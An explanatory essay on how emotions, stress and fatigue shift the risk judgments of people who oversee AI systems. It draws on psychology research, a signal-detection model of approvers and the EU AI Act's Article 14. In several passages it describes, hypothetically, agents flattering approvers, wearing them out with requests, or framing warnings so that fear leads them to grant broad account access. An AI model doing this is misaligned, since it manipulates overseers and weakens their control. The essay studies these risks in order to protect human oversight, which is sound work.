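# Protecting the judgment of human overseers from AI influence over their emotional state

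## Human oversight and the emotional state of the overseer

Human overseers of an AI system watch what it does and have the authority to stop or correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns someone to monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. The aim is to make harm rarer and less severe. Lawmakers and AI companies rely on oversight to address the risks that technical safeguards don't remove, so much depends on the overseer's risk perception, which is their judgment of how likely and how severe a harm would be.

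People judge risk differently depending on their emotional state, and overseers get frightened, irritated and tired. Many of the AI systems they review now talk with them and set the pace and content of their work, so a system can influence the state of mind of the person deciding whether to stop it. Its developers may have intended this, or it may be a side effect of training.

### What overseers do

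Overseers of current systems most often approve an agent's actions. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands or sending messages, and developers often make it pause for permission before a step that could do damage, such as deleting files. The overseer reads each request and approves or refuses it. Other overseers score a system's answers, and because developers train later versions on those scores, a lenient rater can make those versions worse. An incident responder has to work out what has gone wrong with a running system and whether to halt it, usually with little time and incomplete information. Other people decide whether to release a system or shut one down, after reading test results and arguing with colleagues for days or weeks.

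Gaube and colleagues distinguish between real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight that leads to redesign or retraining, and compliance oversight that enforces regulations and contracts. The approver and the incident responder work in real time. Raters do systemic oversight, and release decisions can fall under either of the two slower kinds. The pace of the work probably affects which emotions can influence a decision. A burst of alarm can decide an incident response, but it will have faded long before the end of a three-week release review, where gradually growing trust in the system has more time to affect the decision.

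Oversight work can provoke emotions regardless of the AI system's manner. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study was small and the stakes were low, but the frustration came solely from the number of answers to check.

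### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a human overseer must meet four conditions to reduce risk: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, adopts the same conditions and describes real cases that show what happens when one is not met.

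Causal power means the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but they were overloaded, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country reportedly often lacked the training to interpret a tool's scores for the risk of severe partner violence, so they could not be sure what to do with them.

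Self-control means that the overseer can choose any available course of action and follow through on it. Sterz and colleagues write that this requires a person to be in their "right state of mind" and able to keep their attention on the task. An overseer can lose self-control through severe lack of sleep, intoxication, a seizure, or a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone.

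An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce risk while giving other people's interests their due weight. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff were supposed to review the notices. But management set volume targets, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, including exhaustion and motivation but not fear, anger or affection, though they add that the list is not exhaustive. Treating emotional state as part of self-control therefore extends their scheme. An example shows the reason for extending it. Suppose an approver has spent an hour in pleasant conversation with an agent that praises her judgment, and the agent then requests permission to change a payment system. The conversation has changed only the emotional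 state in which she decides. She still has the same logs, the same button for refusing and the same desire to prevent harm.

Read strictly, the definition could imply that she has lost no self-control, since it concerns what an overseer *can* do and she can still refuse. But Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and their example of the dull job involves a pull on attention that a few people could resist. A feeling that makes refusal harder is the same sort of pull. Gaube and colleagues allow for such feelings more explicitly by counting willingness, which for them includes tolerance for risk and a sense of responsibility, as part of an overseer's capability to intervene.

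Emotions affect oversight mainly, but not only, through the overseer's self-control. Fear may affect epistemic access by changing which part of a log a person reads. Pity for a system affects intentions, because it gives the person deciding whether to shut the system down an aim besides preventing harm.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, including certain systems used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Article 14 obliges the provider, the company that develops the system, to supply it in a form that lets overseers do five things:

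- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, does not mention emotion, mood, stress or fatigue. Most of its list of what overseers must be able to do concerns knowledge and the power to act. Sterz and colleagues also connect the provisions on overriding and stopping the system with self-control, since an overseer must be able to decide to use them. They find it odd that the text singles out automation bias when so many other biases and states affect overseers.

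Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, confirm that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, and report finding no explanation for this choice in the legislative history. They list tiredness among its causes, based on the psychological literature, so the article indirectly touches on one state of the overseer. They also point to a mismatch, because the provider must make overseers aware of the bias while the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls workload and working conditions. The same mismatch would apply to stress and fatigue. Flattery is different, because the provider has a lot of control over how the system talks.

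Laux and Ruschemeier mention proposals for reducing racial and gender bias in American courts that include work interfaces designed not to provoke frustration or anger. The AI Act does not require anything comparable from providers, and a separate provision limits how employers may use AI to measure workers' emotions. Article 14 does name one bias, but according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), setting clear standards for when overseers have recognised it is an unsolved problem.

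### Emotion, mood and the source of a feeling

Psychologists use "affect" for any feeling of goodness or badness. In *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) distinguish emotions from moods by whether the feeling is about something. An emotion is relatively intense and has an object, such as an approver's anger at a colleague or fear of losing the database. A mood is milder, lasts longer and has no particular object. Emotions can fade into moods, as when the approver's anger passes but leaves them generally irritable for the afternoon.

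For oversight, it is more useful to divide emotions by cause. An integral emotion comes from the matter the person is deciding, while an incidental emotion comes from something else and carries over into the decision. If an agent asks permission to delete the only backup and the approver is alarmed, her alarm is integral. If she is on edge because of a phone call from her landlord, that emotion is incidental, though it may feel much the same while she reads the request.

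Integral emotion is often useful. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014), a review of 35 years of research, describes patients with injuries to a brain region that integrates emotion with thought. In gambling experiments, these patients kept choosing a riskier option over a safer one, even to the point of bankruptcy, although they understood it was the worse choice. They seem to have lacked the bodily signals that give other people a reasonable fear of high risks. An overseer with no feelings about danger would not obviously be a better one. But integral emotion can also mislead. Someone afraid of flying may drive instead, which is far more dangerous over the same distance.

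There is no such reason to treat incidental emotion as informative. In a 1983 experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, the first to show its effect on risk perception, participants read newspaper stories and then estimated how many people die of various causes. Those who had read distressing stories gave higher estimates than those who had read cheerful ones, even for causes of death unrelated to the story. But according to a later review by Lerner and Dorison, one family of theories holds that two unpleasant emotions can affect certain decisions in opposite ways, so "negative emotion" is too broad a label for predicting what an overseer will do.

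These experiments concerned death rates, gambles and travel. An approval queue differs in one way because what the overseer is judging can itself cause a feeling unrelated to its danger. An agent's compliments come in the same conversation as its request, but the pleasure they give is incidental to whether the request is safe. A soothing description of a risky command is harder to classify. The calm it produces is integral because it is about the command, but it depends on the wording, and the command would do the same damage if it were described more bluntly.

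### Two ways to miss a danger

Emotional state can make an overseer less able to tell dangerous outputs from safe ones, or less willing to flag them. Both lead to missed dangers, so counting misses alone cannot show which occurred. Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying how people pick out rare signals from noise, measures the two separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

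Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. Each action gives the reviewer some impression of danger, which the theory treats as a number. For both safe and dangerous actions, these numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for safe actions and higher for dangerous ones, where it is written d′ ("d-prime"). The value of d′ is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, or how well she tells dangerous actions from safe ones. She stops every action whose impression exceeds a threshold *t*, called her *response criterion*. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, she catches a share Φ(d′ − *t*) of the dangerous actions and wrongly stops a share Φ(−*t*) of the safe ones.

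| Reviewer | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold *t* | Dangerous actions caught, of 10 | Safe actions stopped, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 2 | 1.0 | 8.4 (84%) | 157 (16%) |
| Reassured | 2 | 1.5 | 6.9 (69%) | 66 (7%) |
| Worn out | 1 | 0.5 | 6.9 (69%) | 305 (31%) |

The reassured reviewer and the worn-out reviewer each let about three dangerous actions through on average. The reassured reviewer can tell safe actions from dangerous ones as well as ever, but she wants more evidence before she acts. The worn-out reviewer has lost half of her ability to tell them apart. Her threshold is lower because the averages for safe and dangerous actions have moved closer together, not because she has become jumpy. It sits exactly midway between the two averages, as the alert reviewer's does.

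A change in risk perception would be expected to shift a reviewer's criterion. If 1 action in 100 is dangerous, a threshold of 1.0 is best for someone who considers a missed danger 99 times as bad as a needless stop. The reassured reviewer's threshold of 1.5 would be best for someone who put that ratio at about 36, or who kept it at 99 but believed that only 1 action in 270 was dangerous. She can drift from 1.0 to 1.5 without any change in the agent if harm comes to seem less bad or less likely to her.

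The two reviewers need different remedies. A firm rule about what to refuse could bring the reassured reviewer back to a threshold of 1.0, with about 91 more needless stops. With the same approach, the worn-out reviewer could catch 84% again only by lowering her threshold to 0, and she would then stop 495 safe actions, half of the total. She needs rest, fewer requests or clearer information. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that needless stops also do harm, because overcorrection costs the deployer money and can violate the rights of the people whom a decision concerns.

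The percentages assume that impressions of danger follow two bell curves, which real impressions will not do neatly. The distinction between perceiving danger less well and demanding more evidence of it does not depend on that assumption.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about emotional influence on overseers depends on four premises, which must all be true for the same person and the same decision.

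1. *An overseer's emotional state changes their judgment of risk or their willingness to intervene.* Either would be enough. A responder may judge an incident correctly and still hesitate to halt the system.

2. *An AI system can bring such states about.* The premise covers manipulation, which is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, but it does not depend on it. An agent that wears out its approver with trivial requests would satisfy it as well. Experiments in which a psychologist induces the feeling, with newspaper stories for instance, support the first premise and leave this one open.

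3. *The resulting change does not track the real risk.* Alarm that rises when an action is dangerous and subsides when it is safe makes an overseer better. The argument concerns feelings that would be just as strong if the action were harmless, or just as pleasant if it were a disaster.

4. *The overseer does not notice the change and correct for it.* Lerner and colleagues report that incidental emotion typically carries over without awareness. Västfjäll and colleagues describe experiments in which the effect of a mood disappeared once people realised that something irrelevant, such as rainy weather, had caused it. Anxious people in another study went on relying on their mood even after the experimenters had made its source plain, and some people overcorrect when they believe that a feeling will sway them. So this premise will hold for some overseers and fail for others.

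Therefore oversight can fail even when the overseer has the information and the authority to prevent the harm.

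## Fear and anger

Fear and anger are both unpleasant, and psychologists long assumed that feelings affect judgments of risk mainly through their pleasantness. On this valence-based view, people in a bad mood expect bad outcomes and people in a good mood expect good ones. Johnson and Tversky's 1983 experiment with newspaper stories fit this view well. If pleasantness were all that mattered, fear and anger would both make an overseer more cautious, and the main harm would be needless stops.

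*Beyond valence* (Lerner and Keltner, 2000) argued for the appraisal-tendency framework, a theory in which fear should raise estimates of risk and anger should lower them. The theory implies that an angry overseer may let dangerous actions through, because she sees less risk than she would if calm.

### How the framework works

The theory starts from appraisals, the interpretations of a situation that go with particular emotions. In the 1980s, the psychologists Smith and Ellsworth asked people to recall emotional experiences and rate the events on pleasantness, certainty, control, responsibility, effort and attention. Fear went with uncertainty and a sense that circumstances controlled what happened. Anger went with certainty about what had happened, blame for another person, and a belief that people could control such events.

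An emotion also directs a person's thinking towards the problem that caused it. This helps with that problem, but the person keeps interpreting events the same way after turning to something else. An approver who is furious with a colleague for breaking a server may still feel, when reviewing an agent's next request, that events are predictable and that people can fix what goes wrong.

Earlier research found that a hazard seems riskier when people consider it uncertain or beyond their control. Fear makes a new situation seem less certain and harder to control, so people see more risk in it, and anger has the opposite effect.

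Lerner and Keltner expected an emotion to stop affecting unrelated judgments once the problem that caused it was solved, even if the feeling lingered. They cited an experiment in which anger about a crime made people more punitive in unrelated cases, but only if the criminal had escaped punishment. They also expected the effect to weaken when people monitor their own judgment, for instance because they will have to justify it.

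There is some direct evidence that fear and anger affect risk perception through appraisals. Lu, Xie and Zhang (2013) found in *Focusing on appraisals* that anger lowered people's perception of driving risks and fear raised it. When participants reappraised their situation in terms of certainty, control or responsibility, the difference shrank or disappeared.

### Early evidence for opposite effects

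Lerner and Keltner first tested the theory on 97 undergraduates. They completed questionnaires about how prone they were to fear and anger, then estimated how many Americans die each year from 12 causes, including strokes, floods and brain cancer. Students more prone to fear gave higher estimates and those more prone to anger gave lower ones, after adjustment for the other emotion. The effects were modest, equivalent to partial correlations of about 0.24 for fear and −0.20 for anger, and the anger result was barely statistically significant.

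This study measured *dispositional* emotion, a lasting proneness to a feeling. It could not show that the feeling caused the estimates, because people prone to fear may differ from others in many ways. To show causation, an experimenter has to *induce* the emotion in people chosen at random.

Lerner and Keltner's *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reported four further studies. In the first, 75 students chose between a safe and a risky programme for fighting a disease. Fear-prone students tended to prefer the safe programme, and anger-prone students the risky one. In the second, 601 students judged how likely various good and bad events were to happen to them compared with other people. Angry students' answers were closer to those of happy students than to those of fearful students. The third, with 118 participants, found a much smaller gap between fear and anger when it was clear how certain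 and controllable an event was. Feelings have more room to affect judgments of ambiguous events. The fourth study induced emotions and found the same opposition between fear and anger, which depended partly on how much control people felt they had.

*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) studied the effect outside the laboratory after the attacks of September 11, 2001, using a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism* (Carnegie Mellon News) describes two waves of questions, answered at home through internet-connected televisions. The first came nine days after the attacks. Eight weeks later, the researchers randomly assigned the same people to see a media clip chosen to provoke either fear or anger. Those who saw the fear clip then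 perceived greater risks from terrorism than those who saw the anger clip.

People's estimates of the risk from terrorism were high. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reported that respondents put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack within a year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap.

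When people judged the risk of terrorism, the feelings that the clips provoked were integral, because they concerned the danger being judged. But *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker* (Lerner and Tiedens, 2006) reports that anger about the attacks also changed people's estimates of routine risks such as catching the flu, which is the carry-over the theory predicts. The experiment is less informative about the size of each effect. Carnegie Mellon's account mentions no neutral clip, and comparing fear only with anger cannot show how much either emotion changed people's estimates.

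### The registered replication

By March 2022 the 2001 article had almost 5,000 citations, but apparently nobody had published a direct replication. *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendić and Feldman, 2025) repeated the article's first three studies in one online survey of 780 Americans. It was a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected data. Chambers (2024), in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, recommended the finished report after a second round of review.

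The table converts Lu, Efendić and Feldman's results into standard deviations. A value of −0.20 for fear means that people one standard deviation more fearful than average were 0.20 standard deviations less optimistic, with anger and happiness held constant.

| What people judged or chose | Fear | Anger | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism, all 23 events | −0.20 | +0.13 | +0.39 |
| Optimism about good events | −0.12 | +0.27 | +0.31 |
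| Optimism about escaping bad events | −0.16 | −0.09 | +0.24 |
| Optimism, ambiguous events | −0.25 | +0.23 | +0.31 |
| Optimism, unambiguous events | −0.14 | +0.06 (not significant) | +0.38 |
| Preference for the risky programme | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.18 | +0.11 |

Fear and anger again had opposite associations with optimism, both overall and for good and ambiguous events. Anger predicted a preference for the risky programme, but fear did not predict a preference for the safe one.

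The row about bad events matters most for oversight, because overseers judge how likely harm is. For harms such as car theft or cancer, anger-prone people were slightly more pessimistic than others, as the older valence-based view predicts. Their optimism was about good events, such as doubling their income. Without statistical adjustment, they were also less optimistic overall (a correlation of −0.15), because people prone to anger tended to be fearful and unhappy too. Nobody can hold an actual overseer's fear constant while she is angry, so the adjusted figures may be of little use in predicting how she will behave.

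The result for ambiguous events should also be read with caution. Lu, Efendić and Feldman asked participants how certain and controllable each event seemed, then regrouped the events by those ratings. The pattern held, but six of the seven events now classed as ambiguous were pleasant, such as winning an award. That may be why anger was associated with optimism for these events.

The replication also tested hope. Hope is pleasant but, like fear, involves uncertainty and little control, so the framework predicts that hopeful people will be pessimistic about ambiguous events. Instead, they were more optimistic, by about 0.29 standard deviations. This counts against the idea that certainty and control determine an emotion's effect. However, the test was imperfect because the questionnaire came from a tradition that defines hope partly as a sense of being able to reach one's goals, which sounds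 more like having control than lacking it.

### Induced fear and anger

Lu, Efendić and Feldman did not repeat the experiment with induced emotion. Evidence about induced emotion is the kind most needed for oversight, because an AI system that alarms or annoys its overseer changes how she feels at the time, but probably not her temperament.

*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 people. On average, fear went with higher estimates of risk and less risk taking. The correlation was 0.22, so fear accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. The average correlation was 0.15 for experiments that induced fear, 0.16 for studies of fear-proneness in the general population, and 0.33 for studies of people with anxiety disorders. Results varied widely, and Wake and colleagues could not explain most of the variation.

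One of their comparisons fits the framework poorly. If anger lowers perceived risk, frightened people should differ more from angry people than from people in a neutral state. The average effect was 0.13 when fear was compared with anger and 0.25 when it was compared with a neutral state. These figures come from different experiments, so other differences between the experiments might explain the gap, but the figures are no evidence that anger lowers perceived risk.

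The evidence that anger affects *choices* is better. Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers (2022), in *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty*, reviewed 28 experiments that induced emotions unrelated to the decision. They found that anger increased people's preference for risky options, but found no evidence that fear had an effect. According to Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking*, the effect of anger occurs mainly in men.

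Induced fear sometimes has no measurable effect on choices. In *Relief from incidental fear evokes exuberant risk taking*, participants expecting an electric shock showed no clear drop in risk taking. The effect may also depend on how a choice is worded. In *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking*, participants saw frightened or angry faces before deciding whether to gamble, and the faces shifted their risk taking in opposite directions only when the options were described as gains. The five results on losses in Wake and colleagues' analysis averaged roughly zero. Overseers usually have to weigh possible losses, so these findings are a reason to expect smaller effects on them.

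These studies suggest that fear changes people's beliefs about risk more reliably than their actions, while anger has closer to the opposite effect. An angry approver might estimate the danger of a command about as well as usual and still approve it.

### How an overseer's threshold might move

If fear makes harm seem more likely, it should lower an overseer's response criterion. Papini and colleagues (2021) tested something close to this in *The impact of prior and ongoing threat on the false alarm threshold*, which measured how readily people mistake a harmless face for a threatening one. In one experiment, the faces differed in how angry they looked, and people under an ongoing threat raised false alarms more readily. In another, the faces belonged to different people, and a threat that had already ended also had an effect.

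The alert reviewer in the earlier example had a threshold of 1.0. If fear led her to believe that 1 action in 37 was dangerous instead of 1 in 100, and she weighed the two kinds of mistake as before, her best threshold would fall to 0.5. On average, she would then catch 9.3 of the 10 dangerous actions instead of 8.4, but she would also stop 305 safe ones instead of 157. If anger moved her threshold to 1.5, she would miss as many dangerous actions as the reassured reviewer did. The sizes of these shifts are invented, because the studies of fear and anger did not test people reviewing an AI system's actions.

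Fear comes with a sense of not being in control. Instead of blocking more, a frightened overseer may therefore hand the decision to whoever seems to be in control, such as a manager, a security team or the AI system itself. This is a plausible inference from the framework, but in most of the experiments participants made estimates or gambles and had nobody to defer to.

The effect of anger depends largely on what the overseer is angry about. *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions* (Ferrer and Ellis, 2021) combined eight experiments with 5,336 participants. Incidental anger lowered people's perception of risk, but integral anger raised it. An approver who is angry about her rent might therefore approve a risky command, whereas one who is angry with the agent for deleting her files might refuse harmless requests.

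Anger can make people see threats that are not there, even when its cause is unrelated to the task. Baumann and DeSteno (2010), in *Emotion Guided Threat Detection*, asked people in different emotional states to judge quickly whether someone was holding a gun. Baumann told Northeastern University's *3Qs* that angry participants more often mistook everyday objects such as wallets for guns. This does not fit a simple rule that anger makes people less careful about danger. Anger may have this effect because it involves blaming other people, which leads an angry person to expect hostility in particular. If so, an angry overseer would readily suspect an agent of sabotage but be slow to worry that it had made an honest mistake.

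Anger may also affect sensitivity. Lerner and Tiedens link the certainty that comes with anger to shallower thinking, and the uncertainty that comes with fear to deeper thinking. For example, an angry incident responder who feels sure of the cause within a minute may never open the log that contains evidence she is wrong.

### What the overseer is afraid of

In the cases so far, the overseer could safely refuse, but sometimes refusing is also risky. Suppose an agent that monitors a company's network warns its overseer that an intruder is copying customer records, and asks for control of every user account to shut the intruder out. Refusing may let the attack succeed, but the warning may be false, and agreeing would give the agent powers it could misuse.

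Even if fear makes her "more cautious", she could still either refuse or agree, because both options are dangerous. Suppose that when calm she estimates a 5% chance of an attack causing 100 units of harm if she refuses, and a 2% chance of the agent misusing its new powers and causing 400 units if she agrees. The expected harm is 5 units if she refuses and 8 if she agrees, so she refuses. If fear doubles both estimates, the expected harms are 10 and 16, and she still refuses. But if fear doubles only her estimate of the chance of an attack, they are 10 and 8, and she hands over the accounts.

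The outcome therefore depends on whether fear affects judgments of all dangers equally or mainly those of the feared danger. Some evidence suggests the latter. In *What's the Risk?*, people who worried a lot about everyday matters gave higher estimates than others of meeting their everyday fear triggers (a difference of 0.36 standard deviations), but not of meeting a spider or a snake. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, found that living within 100 miles of the site was related to people's estimates of terror risks but not of routine ones. Ferrer and Ellis found larger effects for integral emotions than for incidental ones, even when both worked in the same direction. The flu result from 2003 shows that feelings can also affect judgments of other dangers. But if they affect judgments of the feared danger most, an overseer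 who fears the intruder will tend to become more dependent on the AI.

An experiment on trust between people, reported in Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez's *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, is consistent with this. Participants wrote about something that made them afraid or angry, then made choices for substantial amounts of real money. Fearful participants took less risk than angry ones when the risk came from a lottery, but more when it came from another participant's behaviour. It is an open question whether people treat an AI agent more like a lottery or more like another person, though an agent that talks and offers to help seems closer to a person.

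Fear might also protect her. If uncertainty prompts deeper thought, a frightened overseer might ask for the evidence behind the alarm. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) suggests that people in a negative state may examine a language model's output more critically, but this is a conjecture, and the paper does not separate fear from other unpleasant feelings. Deeper thought also takes time, and the agent's warning implies that she has little. Such thought seems more likely to help someone reviewing a release over several weeks than someone responding to an intrusion.

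If the overseer is afraid of the AI itself, the same reasoning predicts that she will refuse. The nearest evidence is about attitudes toward AI rather than fear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment on national security decisions, 43% of respondents called AI "dangerous". When people trusted AI less in general, their confidence in the particular algorithm had less effect on whether they changed their answers to follow it. So a general fear of AI might make an overseer stricter without making her better at telling a reliable system from an unreliable one.

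Researchers do not yet seem to have tested a choice like this one, so the predictions about her decision are inferences.

| What she fears | Likely effect on her decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder | Grants the agent more power | Inference from studies in which fear attached to its object |
| The AI system | Refuses, or limits its powers | Inference; the nearest study measured trust |
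| The specific action, such as locking every account | Refuses that action, but may accept another from the same agent | Inference from studies of integral fear |
| Something unrelated, such as losing her job | Sees more risk in both options, so the choice could go either way | Experiments support the higher estimates; the choice is an inference |
| Blame for deciding wrongly | Defers to a manager or to the agent | Inference from fear's sense of low control |

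She may be afraid of several of these things at once, and the agent has some influence over which fear dominates because it chooses what to describe. A detailed account of the intruder, with one line about the permissions, directs her fear towards the attack. The agent might write the message that way without intending to manipulate her, since she needs to know about the attack. If the attack is real, her fear of it is appropriate, but that fear is not evidence about whether *this agent* should control the accounts.

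If Lerner and Keltner are right that an emotion stops affecting judgment once the problem that caused it seems solved, her fear may lose its influence as soon as she agrees, even though the agent would still control every account. The relief may itself make her more compliant.

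## Acute stress and calm

The overseer deciding whether to hand over the accounts may fear the intruder, but she is probably also under acute stress. Fear is an appraisal of a particular threat. *Do stress hormones influence choice?* (Sarmiento, Ríos-Flórez and colleagues, 2024) defines acute stress as the reaction to a threat or demand that exceeds what a person thinks they can cope with. A backlog of 400 requests due by noon could cause acute stress without causing fear.

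Experimenters usually cause stress without real danger. In the Trier Social Stress Test, participants do a mock job interview and then mental arithmetic in front of a panel trained to show no reaction. In the cold pressor test, they hold a hand in ice-cold water for up to three minutes.

### How stress unfolds

The body responds to stress in two phases. Adrenaline and noradrenaline surge almost at once, raising the heart rate and focusing attention on the immediate problem. The hormone cortisol rises more slowly and stays high for longer. According to Pabst, Brand and Wolf (2013), it peaks about 20 to 40 minutes after the stress begins. Some of its effects on the brain depend on changes in gene activity, and Sarmiento and colleagues estimate that these effects begin after about an hour.

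Suppose an alarm reaches an incident responder at 2:00. At 2:02 her adrenaline is high, at 2:30 her cortisol is probably near its peak, and at 3:00 cortisol's slowest effects are just beginning. If she learns at 2:10 that the alarm was false, her fear may end then, but her cortisol could still be rising.

Stress also depends partly on how people judge their own resources. *Decisions Under Distress* distinguishes a challenge state, in which people find a situation demanding but believe they can cope, from a threat state, in which they believe they can't. In a challenge state, the heart and blood vessels respond more efficiently, and people tend to approach the problem instead of withdrawing. The study used positive and negative feedback from other people to try to produce the two states. An AI system's comments on its overseer's work are also feedback, so they might affect which state she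 is in.

### Does stress make people take more risks?

*Stress and risk* (Parslow and Rose, 2022) lists 16 earlier experiments that used similar methods and had between 26 and 352 participants each. Their results conflict.

| Effect of stress on risk-taking | Experiments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| More risk-taking, at least in some people or conditions | 5 | Only in people with high social anxiety; only directly after the stress |
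| Less risk-taking, at least in some people or conditions | 3 | Only when choosing between gains; only when choosing between losses |
| More or less, depending on the circumstances | 3 | More in men, less in women |
| No significant effect | 5 | One with 85 children; one with 143 people and the cold-water test |

Differences in method cannot explain all of this. Sarmiento and colleagues point to studies that all used the Trier test and the same game, in which players earn money by pumping up a balloon that may burst. Some found that stress increased risk-taking, some found that it reduced risk-taking, and one found no difference.

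In a 2016 meta-analysis of 32 experiments with 1,829 participants, Starcke and Brand found that stressed people made riskier decisions overall. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations in tasks where taking risks lost people money on average, and almost zero (0.01) in other tasks. An effect of 0.26 is small, meaning that a randomly chosen stressed person would take more risk than a randomly chosen unstressed person about 57% of the time.

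Parslow and Rose ran a larger experiment than most, with 194 participants and a preregistered plan. About 35 minutes after the Trier test began, participants chose between pairs of coin-toss lotteries. Stress did not significantly change how much risk they took. With two equal groups, an experiment of this size would detect an effect of 0.26 less than half the time, so this result alone could not rule one out. However, a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect, and the riskier lottery was not consistently the worse choice, so the meta-analysis implies almost no effect in this task. In *Neither Threat of Shock nor Acute Psychosocial Stress Affects Ambiguity Attitudes*, stress also did not change people's attitudes to risk, whether or not they knew the odds.

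Timing might explain some of the conflict, but studies of timing disagree too. Pabst and colleagues had 40 people bet on dice and found that stress made them more cautious after 5 and 18 minutes but less cautious after 28. In *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner*, people were less cautious shortly after the stress and more cautious 45 minutes after it began. *Making decisions immediately post-stress* found fewer risky choices right after stress, which fits the dice experiment better.

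Cortisol does not seem to have a simple effect either. *Unpacking the link between hormonal fluctuations and risk-taking* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combined 66 results from 3,933 people and found an average effect of −0.04 standard deviations (95% interval −0.17 to 0.09). Opposite effects at different times could still average out to near zero, and Sarmiento and colleagues think a time-dependent effect is likely.

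Parslow and Rose suggest that stress may instead cause mistakes that look like a change in attitude to risk. Suppose two people both prefer the safe option in the same three of ten choices. One never makes a mistake. The other picks the wrong option 10% of the time, so on average she takes the safe option 3.4 times and looks more cautious. If they both preferred the safe option in seven of the ten choices, the same error rate would lower her average to 6.6 and make her look bolder. Only 2 of the 16 earlier experiments took such mistakes into account. For an overseer, random mistakes would reduce her sensitivity rather than change her response criterion.

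It is not clear that stress causes many such mistakes. Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher (2025) found that people's choices stayed consistent despite changes in stress hormones, and described the effects of stress on decisions as "often complex and somewhat unreliable".

In the experiment that tested people up to 45 minutes after stress began, stressed participants showed less regard for a third party when their choices put that person at risk of a bad outcome. Their cortisol levels explained how they gambled for themselves but not how they treated the other person. This result may matter more for oversight than the average effect on gambling, because overseers often decide about harms that would fall on customers or the public. If the result carries over to oversight, a stressed overseer could estimate a danger correctly and still give it too little weight.

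### Deciding before looking at every option

Stress also affects how people search for an answer. In a 1987 experiment, 101 undergraduates solved decision problems on a computer under no stress, controllable stress or uncontrollable stress. Both stressed groups were more likely to answer before considering all the alternatives, and they went through the alternatives less systematically. How students searched was related to whether they answered correctly.

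The students had no time limit, so a lack of time does not explain their results. Being able to control the stress did not affect their performance, although the appraisal-tendency framework treats control as central to fear. Stress also does not seem to make people impatient in general. A meta-analysis of 11 studies found no clear effect on whether people preferred a small payment now to a larger one later.

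An overseer who acts on the first adequate option may miss a better one. Suppose an AI agent starts sending strange emails to customers. The overseer could shut it down, block only its access to email, or isolate it and keep it running so that colleagues can find out what went wrong. If she is stressed, she might shut it down without considering the other two options. That would be safe, but if her first idea were to ask the agent for an explanation, the emails would keep going out.

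Some of the damage may come from losing track of information. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis, found that stress impaired working memory, which holds information in mind for immediate use, and the ability to switch between ways of thinking. In an experiment described in a New York University press release, participants learned that one image signalled an electric shock and another was safe. The experimenters later paired the safe image with shocks, and stressed participants reacted less strongly to it than the others did. A stressed approver who has learned that an agent's requests to copy files are harmless might similarly be slow to react when it starts copying them to an outside address.

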